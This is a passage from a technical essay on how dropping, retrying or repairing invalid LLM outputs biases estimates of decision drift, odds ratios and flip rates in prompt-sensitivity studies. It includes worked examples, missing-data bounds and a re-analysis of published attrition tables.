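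Even that figure combines malformed JSON with API errors, which the paper doesn't separate. The evidence about which caused the losses is mixed. Llama-3.3-70B lost 400 of its 2,160 runs, more than half of all the losses, while Llama-3-8B lost only 10 through the same service. The larger model should be at least as good at writing JSON, so this suggests API errors. In the free-text experiment, however, all 2,880 free-text runs returned a decision, while 115 of the JSON runs did not. That suggests malformed JSON, because API errors should affect both formats about equally. These were separate experiments, so both explanations could be right. The error logs would show how much each cause contributed.

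The paper also seems to treat failures differently from one side experiment to another. In the test that removed the rules against personal stories and moved the story into the case facts, the failure rates average 9.1%, and 9.1% of the 11,520 runs are missing from the analysis, so the failures were evidently left out. In the comparison of four-field and two-field schemas, the failure rates of 5.6% and 2.1% imply about 220 failures, but the paper counts 5,749 responses from 5,760 runs. In the test with the inserted instruction, the failure rates imply about 940 failures, but only 15 runs are missing.

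So some analyses apparently include replies that others would exclude, and the paper doesn't explain how those replies enter the approval rate. They don't seem to count as denials, at least in one borderline loan case where 4.1% of runs failed and the approval rate was still 100%. The inconsistency makes drift hard to compare across experiments, but it probably doesn't change the paper's main conclusion, since drift is close to zero in nearly all of them.

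### What to do with a failed reply

An evaluator can drop invalid replies, count them as wrong, keep them as a separate outcome, retry the prompt, repair the reply with a second call, or enforce the schema to reduce failures. For example, 100 runs of the mortgage case might produce 12 valid approvals, 68 valid denials, 10 malformed replies with a readable decision (six approvals and four denials), and 10 requests for documents.

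| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop | 15% approvals (12 of 80) |
| Count as wrong | 32% wrong decisions (32 of 100) |
| Keep as a separate outcome | 12% approvals, 68% denials, 20% invalid |
| Retry until valid | 15% approvals, on average |
| Repair the malformed replies | 20% approvals (18 of 90) |
| Enforce the schema | Depends on what the model writes instead |

The simplest treatment is to drop invalid outputs. The resulting valid-only estimate describes the model's behaviour only when it follows the format, and it can bias a comparison if the story affects which replies are valid.

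Counting failures as wrong makes sense in an accuracy test, because a user who needs JSON can't use a reply that doesn't parse. It works badly in a study of drift, because a failure then counts as an approval in cases that should be denied and as a denial in cases that should be approved. The main benchmark has six cases that should be denied (or told to wait) and three that should be approved, so the same broken bracket would raise the approval rate in some cases and lower it in others. Assigning every failure a fixed value such as DENY avoids that problem but records decisions the model never made.

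Counting invalid outputs as a separate outcome keeps the most information. The evaluator can report how the story changed the shares of approvals, denials and failures without assuming what a failed reply meant. This works better if the failures are also divided by type, because 10 requests for documents and 10 missing brackets shouldn't be combined into a single 20% failure rate.

Retrying looks more thorough than dropping, but for a single prompt it gives the same result. Let $v$ be the probability that a reply is valid and $a$ the probability that it is a valid approval. If each attempt is independent, the final reply is an approval if the first attempt is one, or if the first fails and the second is one, and so on:

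$$a + (1-v)a + (1-v)^2a + \dots = \frac{a}{v}$$

Dropping invalid replies also gives $a/v$, since it divides the valid approvals by all valid replies. In the example, dropping and retrying both give 0.12 / 0.80 = 15%. But retrying makes failures look rarer. With up to three attempts per run, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of runs would end without a valid reply, and a study that published this figure would appear to have almost no attrition even though the model fails a fifth of the time. If the failure rate were 10% in the control condition and 20% with the story, three attempts would shrink the difference from 10 points to 0.7 (0.1% against 0.8%). The evaluator should therefore report the failure rate on the first attempt.

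Dropping invalid replies and retrying them can give different results when an evaluator pools replies from several cases, because dropping gives less weight to cases with more invalid replies. Suppose a model always gives valid denials in one case. In a second case, half of its replies are invalid, and 60% of the valid ones are approvals. With 100 runs of each case, dropping leaves 30 approvals among 150 replies, or 20%. Retrying until every run is valid gives 60 approvals among 200 replies, or 30%. Averaging the two cases' approval rates gives 30% with either method.

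The equivalence also assumes that every attempt uses the same prompt and settings. Many programs change the prompt on a retry by adding a message that explains what was wrong with the first reply. At temperature 0, a retry will mostly repeat the same mistake, so it helps mainly with API errors. Chun and Elkins mention retries only when explaining the cost of their temperature-0 experiment and side experiments, and they give neither the number of retries nor the failure rate before them. The published failure rate of 6.5% at temperature 0 may therefore understate how often the models failed on the first attempt.

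Repairing malformed replies recovers decisions that would be lost if the replies were dropped. In the example, repair raises the approval rate from 15% to 20% because most of the malformed replies were approvals. A program that closes brackets or removes a code block can't change the decision, so it is safer than a second call to a model. The second call can handle messier replies, but it needs an output option for replies that contain no decision. Otherwise it will turn the requests for documents into approvals or denials.

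Enforcing the schema prevents most malformed JSON and missing fields, but it can also make a model give a decision when it would otherwise have asked for documents, as in the masking example at the start. These failures then don't appear in the data. A small batch of unenforced runs is therefore useful even in a study that relies on enforcement, because it shows which replies the schema is replacing.

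### How scoring rules have moved published results

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Biased Towards Output Formats!*, separated the scores that evaluators often confuse. Their systematic score is the share of all questions with a correct answer in the required format. Their true score is the share with a correct answer in any form, which requires a perfect reader. Since no such reader exists, they estimate the true score by dividing the systematic score by the share of replies that follow the format:

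$$\text{estimated true score} = \frac{\text{systematic score}}{\text{share of replies in the right format}}$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Sixty replies follow the format, and 48 of them are correct. The other 40 break the format, and 12 of them are correct. The systematic score is 48%, the true score is 60%, and the estimate is 48% / 0.6 = 80%, which is the accuracy among valid replies. The estimate equals the true score only if valid and invalid replies are equally accurate, but here 80% of valid replies and 30% of invalid ones are correct.

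Do and colleagues count the estimate as reliable only if enough replies are in the right format to keep the margin of error within 5 points. By that test, 78.3% of their results were reliable. But the test covers only sampling error, so it can't detect whether a model breaks the format more often on questions it tends to get wrong.

In the paper, models answered multiple-choice questions with either the letter of the option or its text. Mistral 7B scored 58.69% with letters and 4.22% with text, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores differed by 19.03 points. Some of Mistral's gap could come from the scoring. The researchers set the estimate to zero for any test in which no reply follows the format, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero. The 4.22% average might include some of these zeros, which would reflect failures to follow the format rather than wrong answers.

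They also reduced the variation in GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores across seven ways of marking the final answer, such as bold type or double brackets. The variance fell from 235.33 to 0.71, so the standard deviation fell from about 15 points to less than one. Their methods, which included worked examples, repeated format instructions and fine-tuning, were meant to make the model follow the format more often. When nearly every reply is valid, the valid-only estimate covers nearly every answer, so part of the improvement may come from better coverage rather than better answers.

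Lee and colleagues tried to get closer to the true score with a program that first parsed the required format and, if that failed, searched the text for an answer. This worked well for multiple-choice questions, but in maths it missed correct answers such as "10%" where the answer key had "10", or "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key had "3,5,7". Misses like these explain why the apparent format tax on the maths task shrank by about a third when a model judged the answers instead.

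The errors were a problem because their frequency depended on the format. In a comparison across ten models, the judge accepted answers that the program had rejected in 3.3% of free-form replies, 4.4% of JSON replies and 10.5% of Markdown replies. Using the program alone would therefore have understated Markdown's score by about 7 points relative to free form. The program accepted an answer that the judge rejected in only 0.1% of replies in each format. Lee and colleagues decided against writing a separate extractor for each format because one might have been less strict than another.

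In the same data, the measured effect of enforcement on accuracy depends heavily on whether a broken format counts as a wrong answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% and lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 55.7% when correct answers counted in any form. If valid and invalid replies were equally accurate, also requiring a valid format would put accuracy at about 32% without enforcement and 51% with it, a gain of 19 points instead of a loss of 1.6.

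The choice of denominator for accuracy can also change which model scores higher. In *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2025, first posted in 2024), Bradley made a reading test harder by replacing a growing share of the characters in each passage with random ones. Some replies were invalid, mostly because their JSON didn't parse and occasionally because the model refused. Bradley therefore describes accuracy both as correct answers divided by valid answers and as correct answers divided by questions asked.

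The choice of denominator can change which model scores higher. Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions. The first gives 900 valid answers, of which 450 are correct, and the second gives 600, of which 330 are correct. The second model scores higher per valid answer (55% to 50%), but the first scores higher per question asked (45% to 33%). Bradley plots both versions, along with the rate of invalid answers. However, the captions of his main figures describe the denominator as questions answered "instead of" answers parsed, while the appendix says that the main results use valid answers, so it is unclear which version the main figures show.

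Bradley expected schema enforcement to make invalid answers a minor concern, because refusals were only a small part of them. That was reasonable for a multiple-choice test, where every question has a correct option, but it is less so for decisions, where the model may have good reason to give an answer that isn't on the list.

Scores on information extraction also vary widely between formats. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) asked 13 open-weight models to extract items such as names and places in seven benchmarks and return them as JSON, XML or simple label-value pairs. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. The requested format changed the score by 2 to 46 points, depending on the model and dataset. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) reports a similar range, with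 shifts of over 40% in some cases, and found that no format was best throughout.

A 46-point drop in F1 could mean that the model found fewer names, or that it found them but wrote them in a form the parser couldn't read. The F1 score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the parsing failure rate is needed too. Lepagnol and colleagues used standardised, open-source prompts and parsers, so others can at least check how each parser treats a broken reply.

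They also propose choosing the best format for each model and dataset using a small development sample. For a sensitivity study, that sample should contain only control prompts, and the evaluator should choose the format and parser based on their failure rate and agreement with human readers. An evaluator who chooses them after seeing the drift could, even unintentionally, pick the combination that gives the expected result.

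## How dropping invalid outputs biases a sensitivity estimate

An estimate of decision drift from valid replies alone is correct if the dropped replies would have split between APPROVE and DENY in the same proportions as the valid ones. Whether this holds depends on why the replies failed. The comparison applies only to failed replies that contained a decision, since a request for more documents doesn't contain one.

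### Three kinds of missing reply

Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Replies are *missing completely at random* if failure is unrelated to the case, the condition or the decision. A server outage that destroys 3% of runs at arbitrary moments would qualify. The remaining replies are then a smaller random sample, so the estimate is less precise but not biased.

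Replies are *missing at random* if failure depends on things the evaluator has recorded, but not on the decision once those are known. Suppose one case file is so long that 20% of replies hit the token limit, approvals and denials alike, while the other cases lose 2%. The loss depends on the case, but the valid replies within each case still represent all the replies to it. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines*, Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues (2025) considered a similar problem when they chose a 44-item questionnaire for language models, expecting a longer version to lose more answers because of the models' memory limits.

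Replies are *missing not at random* if the chance of an invalid reply depends on the model's decision, even among runs of the same case in the same condition. A filter that requires a rule citation could cause this, since an approval that breaks the rules may have no rule to cite.

Completely random failures seem to be uncommon. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, tested whether its parsing and API failures varied with the model, subject, difficulty and reply length. The results suggested that the failures were not completely random. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), only Claude Fable 5 returned empty replies in the strictest runs. It did so in 2.2% of the runs on sunk costs and 19.6% of those on anchoring, the pull of a number mentioned earlier.

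The experimental condition can also affect how often outputs are valid, and not always in the expected direction. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) gave a model either clean evidence or evidence that had lost information in compression. The parser could read 30 of 59 decisions based on clean evidence and 51 of 60 based on compressed evidence. All 30 readable decisions in the clean condition met the study's success criterion, and none of the 51 in the compressed condition did. Dropping unreadable replies would give a gap of 100 percentage points between the conditions, while counting them as failures gives a gap of 51.

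Some researchers are too quick to treat lost outputs as random. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds of missing data, and lists slow connections, rate limits and safety refusals as causes of completely random loss. Losses from rate limits may well be random, but a safety refusal usually depends on the content of the prompt, which is what a sensitivity study changes.

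An evaluator can check whether failures vary with the case or the condition, but can't tell from the valid replies alone whether failures also depend on the model's decision. When patients leave a medical study, researchers often can't find out whether the missing data depend on the patients' outcomes. Language model evaluators can usually learn more, because the failed replies are still on file and a person can read a sample of them.

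### The odds of approval after filtering

The size of the bias follows from a short calculation. Suppose a model decides a case $N$ times and approves in a share $p$ of the runs. Let $v_1$ be the share of approvals that survive the filter and $v_0$ the share of denials that do. The filter leaves $Npv_1$ approvals and $N(1-p)v_0$ denials, so the observed odds of approval (approvals divided by denials) are

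$$\frac{Npv_1}{N(1-p)v_0} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{v_1}{v_0}$$

The observed odds are the true odds multiplied by $v_1/v_0$, so the filter changes the odds only if $v_1$ and $v_0$ differ. For example, if it removes half of the approvals and half of the denials, the odds stay the same.

To compare conditions, divide the odds with the story by the odds without it. This is the odds ratio, and it equals 1 if the story has no effect. The observed value is

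$$\text{OR}_{\text{observed}} = \text{OR}_{\text{true}} \times \frac{(v_1/v_0)_{\text{story}}}{(v_1/v_0)_{\text{control}}}$$

The filter distorts the odds ratio only if $v_1/v_0$ differs between the two conditions. If approvals fail more often than denials but $v_1/v_0$ is the same in both conditions, the last term equals 1 and the odds ratio is correct.

Unlike the odds ratio, decision drift can change even when the filter acts the same way in both conditions. Suppose the true approval rates are 30% in the control condition and 35% with the story, and the filter removes half of the approvals and none of the denials in both. The observed rates are 17.6% and 21.2%, so a drift of 5 points shrinks to 3.6. If the true rates are 80% and 90%, the same filter produces 66.7% and 81.8%, and a drift of 10 points grows to 15.2. The odds ratio stays at 1.26 in the first case and 2.25 in the second.

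*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* makes the same contrast for regression models. When missingness depends on the outcome, complete cases give biased estimates in linear regression but not in logistic regression, which estimates odds ratios. For a yes/no decision, the slope in a linear regression on the condition is the drift. The paper notes that this estimate is still unbiased if the true effect is zero. A filter with the same $v_1/v_0$ in both conditions therefore can't create a drift where none exists, though it can shrink or enlarge a real one.

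### Three worked cases

In the following cases, each condition has 1,000 runs and the true approval rate in the control condition is 30%. In (a), the story has no effect on decisions, but 20% of the approvals in the story condition fail the filter. In (b), the story raises approvals to 35%, and 20% of them again fail the filter. In (c), the story also raises approvals to 35%, but the filter drops 100 denials from the control condition and 100 approvals from the story condition.

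| | Valid approvals, control | Valid approvals, story | True drift | Observed drift | True odds ratio | Observed odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 300 of 1,000 | 240 of 940 | 0 | −4.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| (b) | 300 of 1,000 | 280 of 930 | +5.0 | +0.1 | 1.26 | 1.01 |
| (c) | 300 of 900 | 250 of 900 | +5.0 | −5.6 | 1.26 | 0.77 |

The filter creates an effect in (a), hides one in (b) and reverses one in (c). Using the odds ratio doesn't remove the bias, because $v_1/v_0$ differs between the conditions in all three. More runs don't remove it either. With 100,000 runs per condition, the drift in (b) would still be +0.1, and the narrow confidence interval would make the study look more convincing.

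None of the cases requires dropping many runs. The story condition in (a) loses only 6% of its runs, because approvals are a minority even before filtering.

In Chun and Elkins, the instruction to approve regardless of the rules may have caused losses like those in (a) and (b). It raised the approval rate from 33.8% to 84.8%, but 27.2% of the replies under it failed, and many of these were probably approvals in malformed output. The 84.8% appears to include most of those approvals. If it covers all 2,880 runs with the instruction, and the roughly 783 failures were all approvals, dropping the failures would have lowered the rate to 79.1%.

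In (a) and (b), comparing attrition between conditions would at least raise suspicion of bias. In (c), attrition is exactly 10% in both conditions, so a test for unequal attrition detects no difference, although the drift estimate is wrong by more than 10 points. Equal drop-out rates do not guarantee unbiased results in clinical trials either, according to work by Bell and colleagues cited in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*.

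The same gap exists in Chun and Elkins's main experiment. They ran a chi-square test for each model to see whether attrition differed between the story and control conditions. The test found no significant difference for Llama-3.3-70B (p = 0.71), which lost 201 runs with the story and 199 without it. But that is more than 18% of the runs in each condition, and the near-equal counts aren't evidence for or against bias because they don't show how many of the lost runs were approvals. There is no particular reason to think the losses were as lopsided as in (c), and a server problem would explain them without any bias.

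Failing the test doesn't prove bias either. Mistral-7B lost 71 runs with the story and 134 without it, but if its approvals and denials were invalid at the same rate within each condition, $v_1/v_0$ would equal 1 in both and the drift would be unbiased.

### How far the odds ratio helps

Loss that depends on both the condition and the decision can bias the odds ratio, as in case (c), but it does not always do so. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) shows that the odds ratio remains correct in large samples if the chance that a record is kept is a product of two factors, one depending only on the condition and the other only on the decision.

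This would happen if two unrelated problems caused the losses. Suppose 20% of approvals lack a citation in both conditions, and the story makes 10% of runs time out, whatever the decision. In the control condition, 80% of approvals and all denials survive. With the story, 72% of approvals (0.8 × 0.9) and 90% of denials survive. The ratio $v_1/v_0$ is 0.8 in both conditions, so the odds ratio is correct even though replies are missing not at random.

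The result explains why epidemiologists can study a rare disease by choosing people according to whether they have it. They include nearly everyone with the disease and only a small fraction of those without it. This is an extreme form of outcome-dependent loss, but the odds ratio is still correct.

In evaluations of language models, whether an output is invalid may depend on something finer than the final decision. *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* examines a yes/no outcome made by cutting a continuous score at a threshold. If the chance of a missing record depends on the score, the odds ratio is biased too. The bias is very small when that dependence is weak, even with a lot of missing data, but it grows as the dependence gets stronger and as more data go missing.

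A model's decision may work similarly if the model leans towards approval to varying degrees but its reply records only approval or denial. Suppose the model approves 300 of 1,000 runs in each condition, so the true drift is zero. Of the 700 denials, 100 are hesitant in the control condition and 300 with the story. Half of the hesitant denials in each condition fail the filter because the model hedges in prose before it starts the JSON, and every other reply is valid. The approval rate is then 31.6% in the control condition (300 of 950) and 35.3% with the story (300 of 850). The filter drops the same share of hesitant denials in both conditions, but the story produces more of them, so the share of all denials that pass the filter falls from 93% to 79%, creating a false drift of 3.7 points.

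Some evidence suggests that hedged replies fail to parse more often. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of "yes" or "no" verdicts earlier in a conversation influences a model's next verdict on a piece of code, an online comment or a meal. The parser could not read 7.09% of 84,088 replies. Most failures came from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which often wrote conditional answers starting with phrases like "This depends on". The failure rate was 9.71% with no earlier verdicts and between 6.29% and 7.38% with them, a difference far too large to be chance.

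Temkit also found that earlier verdicts had about twice as much influence on items where the model was already uncertain (0.36 standard deviations, against 0.15 for the rest). The conditional answers probably came mostly from those items. If so, the parser discarded replies where sensitivity was highest, and the estimate of the overall effect is too low.

As a check, Temkit removed Claude Opus 4.6, which had many failures, from the analysis. The overall effect stayed at 0.17 standard deviations, so the result doesn't depend on that one model. But the check doesn't measure how the model's unreadable replies would have affected the estimate, because removing the model also removes those replies.

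The losses can also come from the software, as they did with an earlier version of Temkit's parser. That version looked for "no" before "yes" at every fallback step, and its patterns for "yes" were narrower than those for "no". Rewriting it to treat the two answers alike moved 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes" and recovered 325 "yes" replies that the old version had dropped. On the same data, the measured effect rose from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations.

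### A pooled drift with no drift in any case

Even if approvals and denials are equally likely to be invalid within each case, dropping invalid replies can bias a comparison of pooled approval rates. Cases with more invalid replies count for less in the pooled rate. If this changes the cases' weights differently in the two conditions, the pooled rates can differ even when the story doesn't affect the approval rate in any case.

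Write $p_k$ for the approval rate in case $k$, the same in both conditions, and $w_k$ for that case's share of the valid replies in a condition. The pooled drift is then

$$\sum_k \left(w_k^{\text{story}} - w_k^{\text{control}}\right) p_k$$

which is zero only if the differences in the weights cancel out.

In Chun and Elkins, for example, DeepSeek R1's drift was zero in each of the nine cases but −3.3 points when the researchers pooled them. They attribute the pooled figure to differential attrition, which means losses that differ between the conditions. The arithmetic supports this explanation, because the pooled drift would also have been zero if every case and condition had the same number of valid replies.

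Very few replies can produce a figure of this size. R1 had 180 runs per condition, 60 in the three cases where the correct decision is a form of approval and 120 in the other six. The following split is hypothetical, but it fits the published total of 307 valid replies if R1 always decided correctly.

| | Control | With story |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies in cases to approve | 53 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
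| Valid replies in cases to deny | 99 of 120 | 106 of 120 |
| Pooled approval rate | 34.9% (53 of 152) | 31.6% (49 of 155) |

The number of valid replies differs between the two conditions by four in the cases to approve and by seven in the cases to deny. R1 never changes its decision, yet the pooled drift is −3.3 points.

The remedy is to calculate the drift separately for each case and then average the results with fixed weights:

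$$\sum_k w_k \left(p_k^{\text{story}} - p_k^{\text{control}}\right)$$

With a weight of 1/9 for every case, R1's drift is exactly zero, no matter how many replies are invalid. An evaluator could instead weight each kind of case by its share of a bank's real applications, as long as they choose the weights before seeing the results and use the same weights in both conditions.

Fixed weights correct for losses that differ between cases, but not for a filter that removes approvals more often than denials within a case, so they leave the three worked cases above unchanged. They also need some valid replies for each case in both conditions. If a case has only two or three valid replies, its estimate will be very noisy but still count for a ninth of the result.

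Pooling models raises the same problem, because models differ in how often they give invalid replies. Weeber and colleagues found significantly more invalid replies from base models than from instruction-tuned ones. An average of only the valid replies from all the models would mostly describe the ones that follow instructions. If a weaker model also fails more often in one condition, the mix of models will differ between conditions. The evaluator should therefore compute drift for each combination of model and case before averaging.

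The main results in Chun and Elkins allow a rough check of how much the weighting matters. The pooled drift across all cases and models is −0.1 points. A plain average of the nine published case drifts gives about −0.4, and a plain average of the eight model drifts gives about +0.2. If every model, case and condition had the same number of valid replies, the three figures would be identical apart from rounding. The spread is about half a point, which is small compared with an equivalence margin of 3 points but larger than the pooled drift itself, so the sign of the pooled drift is not meaningful.

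Invalid replies are probably not the only reason for the spread in run counts. The triage case M1, where the patient's vital signs are normal and the correct decision is WAIT, has both the largest drift (−3.1 points) and the fewest runs (1,282, compared with 1,564 to 1,905 for the others), which suggests attrition. But the runs in the nine cases add up to 14,618, which is 1,946 fewer than the 16,564 valid replies, and the paper reports 1,946 runs for its checks on changed facts. Some of the unevenness therefore seems to come from how the researchers allocated those checks.

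### Why flip rates suffer twice

The flip rate compares two matched runs, so one invalid reply removes the whole pair. If 10% of runs fail independently of each other, the evaluator loses 19% of pairs (1 − 0.9²). The loss is smaller if failures tend to occur in both runs of the same pair, but it can't fall below the higher of the two conditions' failure rates.

*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) uses matched comparisons of this kind. Its simulated survey respondents answer under several emotional conditions, and each comparison keeps only the respondents with a successful reply in both. In one part of the study, 769 of 800 replies were usable after up to two attempts. In the other, 753 of 800 were usable after up to three. If the failures were independent and evenly spread, about 92% and 89% of pairs would survive, respectively.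 The researchers also ran Welch's test, which doesn't need pairs, so it can use a reply whose partner failed. A large gap between the paired and unpaired results would suggest that the lost pairs were unusual.

Dropping pairs with invalid replies can bias the flip rate downward, because unstable cases, where the model is close to choosing either of two decisions, may also produce more invalid replies. Losing pairs at random would only make the estimate less precise. Suppose a study has 800 pairs from stable cases, which never flip, and 200 from unstable cases, which flip 40% of the time. The true flip rate is 8%. A pair is kept only if both runs are valid. If 2% of runs fail in the stable cases and 30% in the unstable ones, about 768 stable pairs and 98 unstable pairs (0.7² × 200) remain. The observed flip rate is then 4.5%, little more than half the true rate.

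Pairing makes the distortion worse than it would be for single runs. Unstable cases make up 20% of the planned runs and 15% of the valid ones, but only 11% of the complete pairs. As with drift, computing each case's flip rate and averaging the rates with fixed weights would restore the 8% in this example, because failures within a case don't depend on the decision.

Chun and Elkins report 194 flips in 6,734 matched pairs, a rate of 2.9%. Their 17,280 planned runs would make 8,640 pairs, so 1,906 are missing. The 716 invalid runs can account for at most 716 of these, and the checks on changed facts probably account for much of the rest. Of the 194 flips, 88 went from denial to approval with the story and 106 went the other way, a drift of −0.3 points among complete pairs. That is close to the pooled −0.1, so the missing pairs seem to have barely affected the drift estimate. The comparison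 is much weaker evidence about the flip rate, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in drift, and the missing pairs could have contained many of both.

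## How far missing outputs could move a result

Readers of a published study usually can't see the discarded replies, but they can work out how much those replies could have changed the result if the study reports the number of planned runs, lost runs and approvals in each condition. Methods for doing this make different assumptions about the lost replies. Stronger assumptions give a narrower range of possible results, but that range can be wrong if the assumptions are false.

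### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds that assume nothing about the missing values. To find the highest possible drift, count every missing reply in the story condition as an approval and every missing reply in the control condition as a denial. Swapping the two gives the lowest possible drift. If each condition has $n$ planned runs, with $k_1$ valid approvals and $m_1$ missing replies with the story, and $k_0$ and $m_0$ without it, the drift lies between

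$$\frac{k_1 - k_0 - m_0}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k_1 + m_1 - k_0}{n}$$

Suppose each condition has 100 runs and 30 valid approvals, and 10 replies are missing with the story and 5 without it. The drift could be anywhere from −5 to +10 points. That range is 15 points wide, or $(m_1 + m_0)/n$, so its width depends only on the share of runs lost. The bounds also hold when some missing replies contain no decision, because a reply without a decision isn't an approval.

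Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, and running more prompts doesn't narrow them if the failure rate stays the same. An equivalence margin of 3 points either way is 6 points wide. If a study comparing two conditions loses more than 3% of runs per condition on average, its worst-case range will be wider than that, whatever the valid replies are.

### Trimming bounds

In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009), the economist David Lee proposed narrower bounds that rely on an extra assumption. They apply only to the effect on runs that would be valid in both conditions. The condition with fewer failures also contains runs that would have failed in the other, so the method removes that surplus. Because nobody knows which replies belong to the surplus, the method removes approvals first to get one bound and denials first to get the other.

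Suppose a share $r_1$ of the runs is valid with the story and a smaller share $r_0$ without it. The share of valid story replies to remove is

$$t = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}$$

If $p_1$ is the approval rate among valid story replies, the rate after trimming lies between

$$\frac{p_1 - t}{1 - t} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{p_1}{1 - t}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 set to those limits. Subtracting the control condition's approval rate from both ends gives the bounds on drift.

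For example, suppose each condition has 1,000 runs, with 900 valid replies with the story and 810 without it, and 30% of the valid replies in each condition are approvals. The story condition has a surplus of 90 valid replies. Removing 90 approvals from it lowers its approval rate to 22.2%, and removing 90 denials instead raises the rate to 33.3%, so the drift lies between −7.8 and +3.3 points. The worst-case range for the same data is 29 points wide.

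The extra assumption, called monotonicity, is that the story may prevent failures or cause them, but not both. This is hard to defend for language models, because a hardship story might trigger a refusal in one case and make a model less likely to break the format in another. It is also unclear what "the same run" under a different prompt means when the software samples each reply at random.

The method fails badly in case (c) of the previous section. The filter dropped 100 denials from one condition and 100 approvals from the other, so there is no surplus to trim, and trimming returns a single value of −5.6 points when the true drift is +5. Evaluators can partly check the assumption by comparing how many outputs each condition lost for each model and case. If the story is associated with more failures in some groups and fewer in others, they should at least trim within each group.

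### Re-analysing a published attrition table

Chun and Elkins lost 716 runs, 338 with the story and 378 without it. Their attrition table lists each model's losses, which is enough to calculate the width of every worst-case range. Calculating where each range lies also requires the number of approvals, which the paper doesn't give by model, so the ranges below combine each model's published drift with the overall approval rate of 35.4%. A somewhat different approval rate would move a range by less than a point and leave its width unchanged.

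| Model | Lost with story | Lost in control | Published drift | Worst-case range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 201 | 199 | +0.8 | −17.8 to +19.2 | 37.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 71 | 134 | −2.6 | −12.7 to +6.3 | 19.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 36 | 19 | +1.1 | −1.2 to +3.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26 | 18 | +0.6 | −1.3 to +2.7 | 4.1 |
| All eight models | 338 | 378 | −0.1 | −4.3 to +4.0 | 8.3 |

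The other four models lost only 12 runs between them.

The pooled range extends beyond the 3-point equivalence margin on both sides, even before allowing for sampling error, so the paper's finding that the effect is negligible depends on an assumption about the missing replies. That assumption is probably reasonable. A drift of +4.0 would require all 338 missing story replies to be approvals and all 378 missing control replies to be denials, which is very unlikely when the valid replies differ between conditions in only 2.9% of matched pairs.

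Llama-3.3-70B has the widest range, although its losses are almost equal in the two conditions, because the worst-case range depends on the sum of the losses rather than the difference, which is what a test for differential attrition measures. The paper examines Mistral-7B, which failed that test, and notes that the overall result holds without it. But excluding Mistral-7B narrows the pooled range only to 6.8 points. Excluding Llama-3.3-70B as well narrows it to 1.7 points, from about −0.3 to +1.4, so missing replies can hardly change the result for the remaining six models.

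Chun and Elkins calculate a "worst-case" bias for Mistral-7B that isn't a full worst case. They divide the 63 extra losses in the control condition (134 − 71) by 1,080 and get 5.8 points in either direction. This leaves out the other 142 lost runs, 71 in each condition, as if they couldn't affect the drift. Lee's method similarly adjusts only for the difference in losses.

Trimming 63 of Mistral-7B's 1,009 valid story replies gives a drift between −7.0 and −0.3 points. The paper's margin of 5.8 points either way would give a wider range, −8.4 to +3.2. Changing 63 replies from denials to approvals moves a rate by 5.8 points in total, so the paper's range is about twice as wide as the change those replies could produce. Under the trimming assumption, the range only just excludes zero, and it would include zero if Mistral-7B approved more than about 40% of applications. The full worst-case range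 easily includes zero. The paper is therefore right to call the Mistral-7B result suggestive, even though its calculation doesn't match the method it names.

### Why every stage needs a count

The paper gives two different sets of losses for Mistral-7B. The text says the model lost 17.8% of its story runs and 24.6% of its control runs, while the attrition table implies 6.6% and 12.4%. The counts at each stage suggest why:

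| Stage | Mistral-7B | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 2,160 | 17,280 |
| Returned by the service | Not reported | Not reported |
| Passed the filter | 1,955 | 16,564 |
| Used to calculate drift | 1,702 | 14,618 |
| In matched pairs | Not reported | 13,468 |

The percentages in the text correspond to 192 and 266 missing runs, which leaves exactly the 1,702 runs used to calculate drift. The number of valid runs left out of the drift analysis, 1,946, equals the number of checks on changed facts, so those checks were apparently counted as lost runs in the text.

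The paper's chi-square test for Mistral-7B seems to use counts of 192 and 266 missing runs instead of the 71 and 134 in its table. The reported statistic is 14.8, which matches the first pair with the usual continuity correction, while the table's counts give 20.7. The same paragraph of the paper reports 63 extra losses, which is the difference between the table's counts. The other pair differs by 74. For Llama-3.3-70B, the paper reports a p-value of 0.71, but losses of 201 and 199 should give one above 0.9.

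The confusion also affects the re-analysis above. The columns of the attrition table add up to 16,564, so they apparently include the checks. The comparison between story and control would then have had fewer than 8,640 planned runs per condition. If none of the 716 failures occurred in the checks, the pooled worst-case range would be about 9.3 points wide instead of 8.3. A count of planned, returned, valid and analysed runs for each model and condition would have settled this.

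### Tipping points

Worst-case bounds give the most extreme results possible. A tipping-point analysis instead works out what the missing replies would have to look like to change the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether that is plausible. If a share $a_1$ of the missing story replies and a share $a_0$ of the missing control replies were approvals, the drift would be

$$\frac{(k_1 + a_1 m_1) - (k_0 + a_0 m_0)}{n}$$

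The table applies this to the pooled results of Chun and Elkins, with drift in percentage points.

| Approvals among missing control replies | Story: 0% | Story: 35% | Story: 70% | Story: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.1 | +1.4 | +2.8 | +4.0 |
| 35% | −1.5 | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
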